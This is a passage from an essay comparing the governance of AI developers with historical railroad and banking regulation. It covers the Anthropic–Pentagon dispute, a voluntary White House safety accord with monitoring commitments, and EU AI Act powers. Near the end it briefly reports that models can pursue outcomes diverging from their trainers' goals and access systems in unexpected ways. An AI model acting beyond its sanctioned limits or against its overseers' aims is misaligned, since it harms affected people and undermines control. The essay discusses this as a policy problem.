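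Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) expects the court to agree, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). In the meantime, contractors may not use Claude in their work for the Pentagon, but other agencies may use it.

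The matter was as public as any on Bodin's list, yet Anthropic had little power over it. The Pentagon could go to other suppliers and did. Anthropic's terms governed only its own product, so the government remained free to build autonomous weapons with another company's. The government's argument would be much stronger if one developer were far ahead of the rest, because that developer's refusal might then determine what the military could do. Hegseth came close to saying so when he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and threatened to treat it as essential to national security.

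Congress dealt with a similar problem in the railroad land grants by making reduced rates for the government a condition of the grants. It could likewise pass rules on AI surveillance that bind the Pentagon and every supplier. Until it does, contract terms will set some of the rules that law would otherwise set. Americans whose records a government agency might search had no part in negotiating the current terms.

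### Who can overrule a developer

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised to monitor its models for dangerous capabilities and unintended hacking, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and put an independent board committee in charge of the whole process. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes its terms as "police yourselves" and carry on.

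The first deadlines came from a meeting between the companies and the administration in early December, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by January 31, 2027. They "will aim" to have their board committees meet by the same date.

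The New York Clearing House was also a private body policing itself, but it had stronger powers. It could inspect its members and expel a bank that ignored its orders, and the members had a reason to be strict because they shared losses on one another's certificates. Under the accord, each company chooses its own auditor, which reports to a committee of that company's board. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the government appoints no common auditor and that the accord specifies no single testing method. The signers did not agree to expel anyone or to pay for one another's accidents.

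The accord has some advantages over the Clearing House. The promises are public, officials have met the companies to set dates, and the text includes the statement that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. Congress followed that path in 1908, but only after a severe panic, when it used the clearing-houses' emergency paper as the model for a public version.

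Binding review is further along in the European Union. Under its AI Act of 2024, the European Commission can demand a developer's documents, test a general-purpose model itself and require the developer to reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict the model or take it off the European market. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers date from August 2026. On paper they are much stronger than those of the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1897, which could condemn a rate but not set a new one.

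The AI Act does not let the Commission set a developer's prices or order the developer to admit the second hospital to a restricted programme. Legal powers also have no effect unless officials are willing to use them. Pennsylvania's governors had the power to revoke the coal companies' police commissions for 65 years before one of them revoked them all.

An AI developer's safety decisions are open to review in Europe. In the United States they depend mostly on the company's own promises, though states such as California and New York have disclosure laws. Neither system gives people much opportunity to contest being refused access.

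### How AI differs from railroads and banks

Railroad track lasts for decades, but Kshirsagar gives AI chips one to three years before wear and newer designs make them uncompetitive. If chips last three years, a company with $12 billion of them has to replace $4 billion worth every year, while $12 billion of track that lasts forty years needs only $300 million a year. The comparison with railroads therefore overstates how long an AI company can benefit from an early lead. It may also understate the harm when a company fails. When a railroad went bankrupt, another company could run trains on its track, but a new AI company can do little with a failed competitor's worn-out chips. If only the richest firms can afford to keep replacing chips, bankruptcies will leave fewer companies in charge. Kshirsagar's argument is weaker if chips stay useful longer than he expects, or if open models need much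 less computing power.

A railroad also served a fixed territory. Shippers in Troy, Alabama, could not switch to a Chinese railroad, whereas an AI customer can download a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. On this point the precedent overstates the danger for most people, although an American defence contractor would have trouble using a Chinese model. But fixed track made the railroads easier to govern. Illinois could regulate a line inside the state because the company could not move it elsewhere. An AI developer can withhold a model from Europe, and Europeans might then press their own officials to relax the rules. A change to ChatGPT also affects more than 900 million users at once, far more people than an unfair railroad rate hurt in Troy.

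AI also changes faster than railroads did, so one company's dominance should be shorter than the railroad precedent suggests, but the law is also more likely to arrive too late. Goldstein and Salib note that trucks eroded the railroads' advantage in the 1920s, and that regulation often outlives the monopoly it was meant for. Dominance in AI should fade sooner if the cost of matching a given model halves every eight months. But the Interstate Commerce Commission waited 23 years for firm powers. Even the European Union took two years from passing the AI Act to being able to enforce it against general-purpose models, and in two years the cost of matching a model would fall by seven eighths.

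AI systems can do things their owners did not ask for, and of all the differences this one has the least precedent. In the Pentagon case, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California listed among the undisputed facts that models, including Claude, can produce responses that diverge from the goals of the people who trained them. The risk grows when a model acts with little or no human supervision. Developers evidently take this risk seriously, since the signers of the accord agreed in December to announce controls that would keep their models from accessing technical systems "in unexpected ways", according to Reuters.

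A developer that cannot control its own model is less like a sovereign, whose orders are supposed to have some effect, so this could be seen as a different problem from private power. But the people affected are still subject to something they did not authorise and cannot escape, and the company may not have authorised it either. Pennsylvania's company police created a milder version of this problem. A railroad could choose and pay a policeman and still not be liable for his arrests, though a court could at least question him.

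The railroad precedent understates the danger from AI companies in one respect. When the Interstate Commerce Commission wanted to know why Spokane paid higher freight rates than Seattle, it could examine the railroads' accounts and question the managers who had set the rates. A public body reviewing an AI company would also have to examine the company's models, because a model, rather than anyone at the company, might have made the decision.
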